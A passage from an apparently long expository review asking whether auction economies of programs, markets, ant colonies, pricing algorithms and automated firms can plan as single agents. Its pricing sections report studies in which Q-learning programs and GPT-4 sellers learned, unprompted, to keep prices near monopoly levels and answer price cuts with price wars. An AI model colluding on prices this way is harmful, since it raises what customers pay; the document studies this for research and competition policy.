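value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of (reward + *γ* × value of the next state).

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. In the table it is 1. If it were 0.3, a mended pump would add only €3 to a repairer's bid, and the scrappers would win. With duplicate bidders, the auction price of each state replaces its value in the equation. Each bidder considers only the immediate reward and the next sale, because the price at that sale already reflects later rewards.

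The market needs the duplicates because with only one seller, the second-highest bid for a repaired pump is zero. If the repairer receives what the seller pays, it gets nothing, so it stops bidding and the pump goes for scrap. Chang and colleagues also tried a version in which the seller still pays the second-highest bid but the repairer receives the seller's full bid. A lone seller could then bid €1,000 and pay nothing, and repairers expecting to receive that €1,000 would bid far too much for broken pumps. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

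These problems appeared in a simulation with a row of six positions and a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Programs bid for the right to move the group one step left or right. Groups without duplicates failed to learn the best route. In groups with bubbles, the program for going left could outbid the one for going right. With duplicates and payments that matched, the programs learned bids close to the true values, and the group went straight to the reward.

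Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the true value is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing only its own bid, but they do not prove that learning always reaches it. There can also be equilibria in which a worse action wins. Suppose an action worth 1 has a bid of 100 and an action worth 2 has a bid of 0. The first action wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither bidder gains by changing its bid.

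### Does the auction plan?

Once the bids have settled, the pump programs choose as a planner would, but they adapt slowly when something changes. Suppose that customers suddenly pay only €3 for a repaired pump, and that copies share what they learn. The winning seller loses €7 on the next pump, and the sellers cut their bids to €3. On the pump after that, a repairer that has paid €10 receives €3. The third pump is the first to go for scrap. In a longer chain of auctions, the lower price would still move back only one auction per pump. A human manager who heard about the new price would start scrapping pumps at once.

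Like the actor-critic system, the auction therefore has a goal that none of its components has, but adapts by trial and error. It can still adapt faster than a single learner. Chang and colleagues trained a group of bidders to open a door and reach a green target, then moved the reward to a blue one. The group learned the new task significantly faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills, perhaps because only a few bidders had to change much.

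A scaffold could remove the delay by first running the auctions on an imaginary pump. It would use the current price list and a program that predicts each action's results, repeat the bidding until the bids stopped changing, and only then release the real pump. The predicted results would then determine the choice, so the group would plan by Carlsmith's definition.

### Economies of language models

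*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Baum's economy with language models. All the agents in a population use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt that determines when it may bid and another that determines what it does if it wins. Altered versions replace agents that run out of money, and rich agents produce variants of themselves. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that these societies have 10 to 17 agents.

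Qi and colleagues tested economies of Llama 3.1 8B agents, each restricted to short outputs, on a set of mathematics problems. After training, the economies' accuracy averaged 43.9%, lower than the 51.9% the same model achieved working alone without restrictions. In the best run, accuracy rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0% afterwards.

The results were better on questions about company accounts, where each agent had only one of four tools. The economy averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for a single agent with all four. Removing the auction lowered the average only to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaces failed agents lowered it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from selecting better prompts, and less from using the auction to choose which agent acts next.

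One reason may be that the bids never change. A new agent receives a bid slightly above that of its strongest rival, which guarantees it one trial. Its wealth then depends on what later agents pay, but its bid does not adjust to reflect what a position is worth. In the auctions of Chang and colleagues, bids do adjust this way. The mathematics population also included agents with the role of planner, so the experiment does not show that a market can produce planning from agents that cannot plan.

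### Why an ordinary market is not one shopper

The designers of these economies gave them an objective by choosing a reward. An ordinary market depends instead on what consumers choose, and even if each consumer chooses rationally, their combined choices may not fit any single objective.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have €12 to spend on rice and beans. Ann first buys six bags of rice and spends the rest on beans. Ben first buys six bags of beans and spends the rest on rice.

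| Price per bag | Ann buys | Ben buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice €1, beans €2 | 6 rice, 3 beans | 6 beans | 6 rice, 9 beans |
| Rice €2, beans €1 | 6 rice | 3 rice, 6 beans | 9 rice, 6 beans |

Together they spend €24 each time. At the first prices, they could have bought nine bags of rice and six of beans for €21, and at the second prices, they could have bought six of rice and nine of beans for €21. A single shopper who made both choices would contradict herself, because each time she would pass up the basket she chose the other time, even though it was cheaper. No utility function fits both choices, so one imaginary buyer cannot replace Ann and Ben in the way that Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires. Ann and Ben are each consistent, but their combined choices conflict because the price change moves the spare money from Ann, who would spend it on beans, to Ben, who spends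 it on rice.

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of individual consumers imposes almost no order on a market beyond a few basic rules. The rules apply to a list that gives, for every set of prices, how much more or less of each good people want than they already own. The list must meet three conditions: what people want to buy is worth the same as what they want to sell, doubling every price changes nothing, and small price changes cause no sudden jumps. Leaving aside prices very close to zero, almost any list that meets these conditions could come from a market of perfectly rational consumers, if the market has at least as many consumers as goods. The consumers' rationality does not even guarantee that prices will settle at a single equilibrium.

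The proof lets the mathematician choose everybody's tastes and possessions, so it does not show that real markets are chaotic. If all consumers spent an extra euro in the same way, their total demand would look like that of one shopper, but economists cannot assume that they do. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman criticised models that replace all the consumers in an economy with one. He argued that even if such a consumer fits past data, it may respond to a new tax differently from the people it stands for. It may also prefer one policy to another when every actual person prefers the opposite.

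### Traders with a veto

According to a family of mathematical results called coherence theorems, a system either acts as if it maximises a utility function or wastes resources that others can take from it. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* argues that financial markets can be very hard to exploit without having a utility function, because their preferences are incomplete.

Suppose Cleo and Dev jointly own one item and exchange it only if neither objects. Cleo cares only about cups and Dev only about plates, so Cleo refuses to swap a cup for a plate and Dev refuses the reverse. As a pair, they are not indifferent between the two items, because an indifferent owner would swap for a one-cent bonus and they would not. Nobody can lead them through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, but what they end up with depends on what they started with. The distribution of wealth has a similar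 effect in real markets, where two markets with the same total goods may accept different offers because earlier trades distributed those goods differently.

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such arrangements are, and explained why with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*. Suppose that Cleo and Dev have a chipped cup. One visitor offers a plate for it, and the next will offer a perfect cup for a plate. Making both swaps would help Cleo and leave Dev no worse off. But Cleo would veto the first swap if she considered it alone, and if she accepted it, Dev would veto the second. They need to agree in advance not to use their vetoes halfway through. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of such a group will tend to make these agreements, and that the agreements fill the gaps in the group's preferences until it acts like a utility maximiser.

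A critical comment on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument considers only one rule, under which each member judges every trade separately and vetoes any immediate loss. A group with a different rule might avoid the bad result and still have incomplete preferences. Even if the objection is right, Cleo and Dev miss the perfect cup because nobody looks two swaps ahead for both of them, which is the kind of failure that planning prevents.

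### One reward or many owners

Whether a market has a single objective depends on where its money comes from and how it is spent. In the Blocks World economy, money enters only when the system finishes a stack, and a program can use it only to bid or to produce new programs. Baum and Durdanovic designed the economy so that everything of value belongs to some program, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. Under these conditions, a new program can profit only by increasing the total reward from outside, so a profitable program contributes to the system's goal even if it does not have that goal itself.

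This unity can survive when rewards come from several sources. Suppose that repaired pumps sell for €3, scrap still brings €4, and a manufacturer pays the repairer €2 for a record of each fault. Repairers now bid €5, so the shop's pumps go for repair. The programs are maximising the sum of what customers, scrap dealers and the manufacturer pay. This sum is a stable objective, although the shop did not choose it and may not know about it.

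The single goal disappears when the proceeds go to owners who spend them on different things. If Ann owned the repair programs and Ben owned the scrapping programs, a change in the price of metal would change which of them had more money, and so whether more was spent on beans or rice. The programs in the workshop would still send each pump wherever it earned the most, but the wider market where Ann and Ben shopped would have no particular goal.

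## Insect colonies: decisions made through traces and contact

Ants can influence one another indirectly, much as a mine closure influences users of tin through the price. Many foraging ants leave pheromone, a scented chemical, on the ground, and other ants tend to follow it. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared environment. Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build. Termites tend to drop soil where others already have, so pillars rise although no termite has a design for the nest.

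Ants are much simpler than traders or office staff, and biologists can give the same problem to a single ant and to a whole colony. So colonies are a good place to look for abilities that a group has but its members lack.

### The short branch and the long branch

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989), Goss, Aron and Deneubourg connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into a short and a long branch. The first ants chose a branch at random, but soon most ants took the short one, without any ant having to compare the two lengths.

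Ants come to favor the short branch because those that take it return sooner. Argentine ants leave pheromone both on the way out and on the way home, according to *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*. Suppose the short branch takes one minute to cross and the long one takes two, and ten ants set out on each. After a minute, the first ten reach the food and turn back. They find scent on the short branch but none at the food end of the long one, because the other ten have not arrived yet. Most therefore return by the short branch and mark it again. Evaporation can add to the effect. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that longer routes between nests get fewer passes, so their scent disappears first.

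The same group of researchers described the choice at a fork with a formula. If *A* ants have already taken branch A and *B* ants have taken branch B, the probability that the next ant takes branch A is

*P*(A) = (*k* + *A*)^*n* / [(*k* + *A*)^*n* + (*k* + *B*)^*n*].

A larger *k* means it takes more scent to sway an ant, and a larger *n* means ants favour the better-marked branch more strongly. With *k* = 20, *n* = 2, *A* = 40 and *B* = 10, the probability that an ant takes the better-marked branch is 60² / (60² + 30²) = 3,600 / 4,500 = 0.8. If *n* were 1, it would be 0.67.

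A single ant's scent has little effect on the next ant's choice. After one ant has taken branch A and none has taken B, the next takes A with probability 0.52. But each ant that follows adds more scent, so a small lead tends to grow. If the branches are equally long, the colony usually settles on one of them, and chance determines which.

The formula describes the traffic more accurately than it describes individual ants. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation* reports that ants tracked in an open arena turned in proportion to the difference in scent between their left and right sides, divided by the total scent. This response is gentler than the formula implies with *n* = 2, but simulated ants that followed it also formed trails.

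The feedback can also keep a colony on a bad route. When Goss and colleagues opened the short branch only after the ants had established a trail on the long one, most of them stayed on the long one. If 300 ants have taken the long branch and none the short one, the formula gives the next ant a probability of 20² / (20² + 320²), or about one in 257, of taking the short branch. Evaporation does not help much while steady traffic renews the old trail.

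Ants do abandon a trail when the food at the end of it becomes harmful. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* reports a field experiment in which researchers offered Argentine ants sugar solution across two bridges and later added boric acid, a poison, to the solution on one of them. The ants abandoned the path to the poisoned food, even though the food was still palatable. A shorter path elsewhere gives them no such reason to abandon the old trail, because the food there is as good as before.

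### Inconsistent ants in consistent colonies

In the market for rice and beans, two shoppers who were each consistent together made choices that no single consistent shopper would make. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found the reverse in *Temnothorax* ants, whose colonies chose consistently even though individual ants did not. These ants live in small cavities and choose a new nest site together when they have to move.

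These ants like small entrances and dark interiors, so an experimenter can make the choice hard by giving nest A a small entrance and a bright interior, and nest B a larger entrance and a dark interior. A decoy might be as bright as A but have a much larger entrance. It is clearly worse than A, so adding it should not affect the choice between A and B. But such a decoy makes the option it resembles look better to many animals, including people.

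Sasaki and Pratt gave a choice of this kind to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The isolated ants' preference between the two good nests depended on which decoy they had met. The colonies' preferences stayed the same with or without a decoy. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an earlier experiment that tested only colonies. The 26 colonies split roughly evenly between two good nests, and decoys had no effect on them either.

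Sasaki and Pratt attribute this to the colony spreading the decision over many ants. A lone ant has to visit all the nests and compare them, and the decoy can mislead it during the comparison. Most ants in a colony know only one nest, so they have nothing to compare it with. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) later looked for this difference directly by testing two models of choice against the behaviour of lone ants and colonies.

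An ant colony can rank nest sites even if no individual ant ranks them. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, modelled ants that each have a fixed standard for sites. An ant recruits nest-mates to a site that meets its standard and otherwise keeps searching.

For example, a colony might have 100 scouts whose standards run from 1 to 100. Nest A has a quality of 80 and nest B a quality of 50, and a scout is equally likely to find either.

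| Scouts' standards | Without a decoy | With a decoy of quality 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 choose A, 5 choose B | about 3 choose each nest |
| 11–50 | 20 choose A, 20 choose B | 20 choose A, 20 choose B |
| 51–80 | 30 choose A | 30 choose A |
| 81–100 | keep searching | keep searching |
| Total | A 55, B 25 | A 53, B 23, decoy 3 |

Nest A leads by 30 scouts in both cases. The decoy draws a few undemanding scouts away from each good nest, but it cannot change how any scout judges those nests. Recruitment then enlarges the lead until the colony moves.

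Colonies do not always choose better than single ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that colonies had no advantage when the difference between the options was easy to detect. Recruitment, which combines the scouts' assessments, can also magnify an early mistake. Sasaki says in the dissertation *Psychology of a superorganism* that it can lock a colony into the worse option.

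Not every group that relies on feedback has stable preferences. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. If the strength stays the same while the number of options changes, the group's preferences can change too. Colonies that resisted decoys in particular choices may therefore be inconsistent in others.

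### Moving a load through a maze

Ants carrying a load together can coordinate by touch, since each one feels where the others are pulling it. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2025), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues used cooperative carrying to give ants and people the same problem at different scales. Each group had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow gaps between three chambers, and the load fit only at the right angles. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Ants vs. Humans* calls this a real-life version of the "piano movers puzzle".

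According to IFLScience's *Watch ants outsmart humans in the piano movers puzzle*, the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, and in groups of about 80, while the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, and in groups of 26. The people pulled on handles fitted with force meters, so that they held the load somewhat as ants do. In some trials they were not allowed to talk or gesture.

In a puzzle given to both ants and people, larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones. Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of people who could communicate did about as well as their average member would have done alone, and groups who could not communicate did worse. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus for *The collective power of ants* that one person still solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants.

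Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement partly to collective memory, meaning that a large group keeps moving in one direction for longer, which helps it avoid repeating mistakes. A small group soon changes course after hitting a wall and may return to the corner it came from. With 80 ants, the load tends to slide along the wall, where it is more likely to reach a gap. The memory is the direction in which the ants are already pulling, so no ant needs to remember the route.

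This memory is very short and contains no map. A person moving a sofa can picture turning it on its side before lifting it. The ants' persistence determines where the load goes next but does not represent what would happen if they turned it. Persistence can even be a handicap. Feinerman explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that ants relying only on their collective motion would get stuck in dead ends, and that individual ants free the group because they know the way. Some of the colony's success therefore comes from what single ants can do.

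### Whose interests a colony serves

The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can usefully treat something as an agent only if its parts serve a common goal, much as ants carrying food home all benefit if it arrives. He calls this condition unity of purpose. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks whole organisms usually meet it, whereas genes and groups usually do not. A deer's heart and legs both contribute to its survival and reproduction, but the deer in a herd compete for food and mates.

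In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen developed a mathematical theory of when natural selection makes a group behave as though it were maximising its own fitness. They found that this happens only when the group's members are genetically identical or, to a lesser extent, when something prevents them from competing to reproduce. In other groups, selection may favour members that gain at the group's expense.

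Ant and bee colonies come close to meeting the condition, since most workers pass on their genes mainly by helping the queen. But honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat many of these eggs. Although this policing makes the colony look more united, Gardner and Grafen deny that it is an adaptation of the group, which makes sense if a fully united group would have nothing to police. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* responds that Gardner and Grafen's link between selection and optimisation can be understood in two ways, with different implications for which groups qualify.

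Unity of purpose gives a colony a stable objective but does not make it plan. Plants also have unity of purpose, and they do not plan. Programs do not compete to reproduce, so unity of purpose is easier to arrange among them than among insects. Conflicts among programs come from the people who supply them, as when the order sender secretly added 10% to the wholesaler's purchases.

### Options that no ant has tried

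Of the four conditions for planning, a colony does worst on the first, a model of what its options lead to. A trail shows how many ants have walked a path, but a path that no ant has walked has no scent to indicate where it leads. The Hanoi programs looked at 46 sequences of moves before playing one, whereas ants that depended on trails would have to try the sequences physically and mark the ones that worked.

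House-hunting looks more like planning. Before the colony moves, its scouts inspect nests it has never lived in. The number of scouts that support a nest works as a rough forecast of how well the colony would do there, and it determines where the colony goes. But the forecast covers only the nests that scouts have visited and the features they respond to. Scouts that respond only to light and entrance size will recruit others to a dark nest with a small entrance, even if it will flood in the first heavy rain.

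A colony pursues an objective and can revise its choices when food turns bad or a scout finds a new nest. It does this mostly by trying things out, and sending scouts limits the harm from mistakes while using few of its resources. Calling this planning would be too loose a use of the word, except perhaps when a colony is choosing a new nest.

Trail-following would need very little change to become planning. Computer scientists have long used simulated ants to find short delivery routes. The ants travel across a map, leave numerical marks on the roads they use, and prefer roads with higher marks. A lorry sets off only after the ants have settled on a route. Each ant is still as simple as one that only follows trails, but the choice of route now depends on travel times predicted from the map for routes not yet tried.

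### AI agents that share a notebook

AI agents can also coordinate through records they leave for one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would do this without knowing that other agents were present. In each run, four agents shared one store of notes. Each agent's instructions described the store as part of its own workspace and did not mention other agents.

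Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, the second had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither knew the other's number. Each looked in the store, found it empty, and saved its own sum (34 for the first, 39 for the second) under the symbol its task used for that sum. When they looked again, each found the other's sum, and both correctly submitted 1,326.

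With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. With private stores and the same instructions, they never did. Their success also depended on being told to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that sentence, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in one of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50, because they looked in the store only at the start.

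The nine models that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested ranged from never saving an intermediate result to always saving one. In 493 of the 501 runs where a note was visible, at least one agent read it. Reading a note did not always help. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents had unrelated problems but saved their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, recognised that it was wrong for its own problem, and submitted 52.

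The experiment shows that a shared record can be enough for coordination, but it does not show that a shared record can turn parts that do not plan into a planner. The agents were language models, some of them very capable, and the task required arithmetic rather than a choice between actions. A simple program could have done the task by saving its result, checking the store again, and multiplying by the value that appeared under the missing symbol.

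Unlike a scent trail, however, a written record can describe an action that nobody has taken. The table in the pump wholesaler's scaffold, for example, has a row for an order of 800 pumps, although the firm has never bought that many.

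## Pricing algorithms and competition: strategies found by trial and error

A shop can set its prices with a program that learns by trial and error. The program tries one price, records the profit, tries another, and gradually settles on the prices that have done well. In simulations, two such programs can end up charging high prices and answering any price cut with a cut of their own, as two shopkeepers might if they had thought carefully about price wars.

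### Scores in place of predictions

A learning program is *model-free* if it keeps a score for each action in each situation and chooses by the scores, without predicting what an action will bring about. The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. After each action, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the new situation).

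The learning rate *α* sets how far one result can move the score, and *δ* sets the weight of later profits. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, and a price has a score of 6. The program charges that price, earns 0.34, and reaches a situation where the best score of any price is 6.5. The score of the price it charged rises to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.5), or about 6.08.

The formula includes the best score in the next situation, so later profits gradually raise the scores of earlier actions, as resale prices did in the auctions for broken pumps. The score is a single number that could be called a forecast of all the profit to come, but it contains no information about what the rival will do or how many customers will leave.

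### Two sellers in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs compete. Each sold a product that cost 1 to make, and customers could buy either product or neither. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A single company selling both products would have charged about 1.93.

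Each program could choose among 15 prices from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 scores, one for each price in each situation. At first the programs chose at random. In the main experiment, they still did so about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

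They measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. Each firm's profit per period was 0.2229 under competition and 0.3375 under monopoly, so a firm earning 0.3203 had a gain of 0.0974 / 0.1146 = 0.85. The average gain was 0.85 in the main experiment and ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across other learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Programs that had no memory, or that gave no weight to later profits, set nearly competitive prices.

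Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both programs had settled on 1.78, the other program responded by charging about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The first program also charged a low price immediately after the forced period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. More than 95% of these cuts were unprofitable, and on average they reduced the first program's profits by 3–4%, counting later profits at a discount.

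### How a table of scores can punish a price cut

To see how this could work, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allowed only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93. With two prices there are only four situations, and a strategy is a list of four answers. One such strategy is to charge 1.93 if both sellers charged the same price last time, and 1.47 if they did not. Suppose both programs follow it and somebody forces program A to cut its price in period 2:

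| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.338 |
| 2 (forced cut) | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.338 |

The cut earns A an extra 0.030 in period 2 and costs it 0.115 in period 3. If A has tried this often enough while learning, cutting scores lower than keeping the price high. A therefore keeps its price high, as a seller who feared retaliation would, although nothing in A represents retaliation. B's low price in period 3 likewise comes from B's own scores, and B is not trying to punish A.

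### One seller or two?

In ordinary periods, a model that treats the two programs as a single owner of both firms predicts their prices fairly well, since they are not far below the monopoly price. The model fails when one program is forced to cut its price. A single owner would raise that price again and leave the other alone, but the programs start a price war that lowers the profits of both firms.

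The results with unequal costs are a second reason to reject the model. An owner maximizing joint profit would sell more of the product that is cheaper to make. When Calvano and colleagues lowered one firm's cost, the programs instead gave a disproportionate share of the gains to the higher-cost firm. With costs of 1 and 0.25, the profit gain was 0.71.

The pair therefore fails Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a single agent that maximises joint profit. It looks more like two sellers keeping to an agreement, although they never made one. The pricing pattern they settle into also differs from pair to pair. Both programs ended up charging the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions.

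### Objections and replies

With middling settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or 97 years if prices change every hour. In the version with two prices, den Boer and colleagues traced the slow learning to the programs' random choices, because cooperating with a rival is unprofitable while it often picks prices at random. The forgiving strategy in the table became stable only once random choices fell below 29%, after about 12,300 periods. Even then, both programs had to try the high price at the same time, usually by chance and often more than once.

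In about 41% of the simulations, both programs ended up using that strategy, and in another 2% both used one that punishes a price cut permanently. In 53%, the programs ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other. When the programs phased out random choices ten times faster, the share of simulations ending in collusion fell from 46% to 16%.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train programs in a simulator first. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tests algorithms that, unlike Q-learning, use the fact that neighbouring prices have similar results. In some runs, these algorithms reached collusive prices much faster, and each program's strategy was the best response to the other's.

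A second objection is that the collusion depends on special conditions. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that both firms must use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Yet a firm could do better with the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. Firms that synchronised their software so closely would probably need an explicit cartel agreement. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Collusion does survive some changes to the set-up, such as random shifts in demand. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Timo Klein found that programs that took turns setting prices also learned to collude if they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles that still kept prices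 above the competitive level.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments keep prices high, from spurious collusion, in which prices stay high because the programs have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable. They may never discover this once they stop experimenting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices became competitive when programs also learned from what other prices would have earned. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply that the programs in that study that learned only from their own results explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. But den Boer and colleagues argue that strategies without punishment can produce the same price pattern after a forced price cut.

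The dispute matters a great deal to competition authorities, but it has less bearing on whether the programs plan, since even genuine collusion of this kind needs only a table of scores.

### Language models as price setters

Language models do not need long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each was told its own costs and sales and both firms' recent prices, but not the demand formula or that its rival was a program. They were instructed to seek high long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices were well above the competitive level by the end. A prompt that emphasized long-run profit led to nearly monopoly profits. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt included the fact that lower prices usually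 sell more. A later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

These sellers may themselves be planning. In every period, each model wrote plans and insights that it was given again in the next period. Some plans included advice against large price cuts "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit". This reasoning includes an action, a prediction of its consequence and a judgment of how desirable that consequence is, which is most of what planning requires.

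A model's written reasons may not influence what it does, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also stresses. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations to early periods, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. The next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about as much. So the written plans do affect prices, although only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

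The models responded to each other's prices much less strongly than the Q-learning programs did. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period. With the other prompt, that cut was about a fifth as large.

Newer experiments suggest that this kind of collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient language models kept prices 36% above the competitive level, four kept them 11% above it, and five kept them 3% above it. The paper adds that such experiments cannot identify the mechanism inside the models. Sellers can also collude by dividing markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models that ran firms divided several markets between them without communicating directly.

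### Firms that survive without foresight

Competition can also select strategies even if no firm learns. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms cannot choose the most profitable action because they do not know what each action will earn. But firms that make losses eventually close. Those that remain have behaved, by skill or luck, more like profit-maximising firms than those that closed did, so an economist can predict much about an industry without assuming that anyone in it has foresight.

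Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, the cars still moving are all on that road, as if their drivers had known about the petrol. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the cars stranded there can start again, so the traffic shifts to that road even though no driver has changed route.

The garden-pump trade could work in the same way. Suppose each wholesaler orders its own fixed number of pumps every March because a clerk once typed that number in. If the best order is usually about 400, firms that order 50 or 1,000 tend to go bankrupt, and most of the survivors order close to 400. The industry then looks well informed and is an as-if agent in ordinary years. What it has "learned" is stored in which firms still exist, much as a firm's knowledge can be stored in its routines.

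Selection of this kind has two limits. It favours the best strategies firms already use, which may be far from the best possible. It also needs variety among firms. If demand doubles and every firm that ordered 800 has closed, the industry cannot shift to 800 until somebody starts a new firm that orders 800 or changes an existing firm's order.

### Changes that nobody has tried out

As with the actor-critic system, we can use new circumstances to test whether sellers' prices come from planning or from strategies that worked in the past. We can change demand, costs or rivals in a way the sellers have never met, then look at their prices before new trials or bankruptcies can correct them.

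Suppose the cost of the product in the game with two prices suddenly rises from 1 to 1.60. A planner told about this would see that 1.47 is now below cost. The Q-learning program would still charge 1.47 after a period in which the sellers' prices differed, losing 0.13 on every sale until enough losses had lowered its score for that price. The comparison is fair only if both are told about the change, but the program cannot take in that information because its only inputs are last period's prices and its own profits.

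The programs already had plenty of experience of price wars before the forced price cut, so it does not test how they respond to an unfamiliar change. In the main experiment, random choices alone had led them to try each price in each situation about 20 times on average. Random demand does not test this either, because the programs had learned under the same randomness.

Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners that had learned in other sessions. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. At first the programs kept trying prices that had worked against their old rivals. They then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so the old scores helped somewhat, but the recovery still came from trial and error. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarise, likewise found that collusion broke down when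 trained programs moved from a training environment to a different market.

The evidence on whether language models plan is mixed. They reached high prices within 300 periods in a market they had not trained on. A new sentence in their plans also changed the next price they set, before they could learn from any sales. But the sentence recommended what to do, so a model that simply followed advice would have reacted the same way.

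Experiments that changed how much weight the models gave to future profit had conflicting results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient models kept prices high and impatient ones priced competitively, as planners would. When Fish and colleagues told their models that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, average prices barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Their instruction didn't specify the strength of that preference, which may explain part of the difference.

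*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also tested language models against Q-learning programs. The two kinds of seller did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods, and prices stayed near the competitive level. The sellers may have failed to adapt to an unfamiliar rival, but low prices may also be the sensible response to a rival that does not cooperate.

A stricter test would give the models a new fact instead of advice. An experimenter could tell one seller, truthfully, that its rival cannot change prices for the next 50 periods. If the seller had kept its own price high only because it predicted retaliation, it would cut that price immediately.

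## Automated corporations: what exists and what is proposed

Besides setting prices, a firm has to hire staff, buy stock, answer complaints and decide what business to be in. An automated corporation would leave all of this to AI systems. Writers have described such firms in some detail, and since 2025 several companies have put AI agents in charge of small, real businesses.

### Two sketches of a fully automated firm

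In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost any job a human can. He is only 25% sure that his sketch is roughly right. The main advantage of such a firm is that it can copy its staff. Once it has one excellent engineer, it can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power. In his main example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what all the copies learn. Before buying another company, it simulates how regulators and rivals would respond and compares a thousand alternative strategies.

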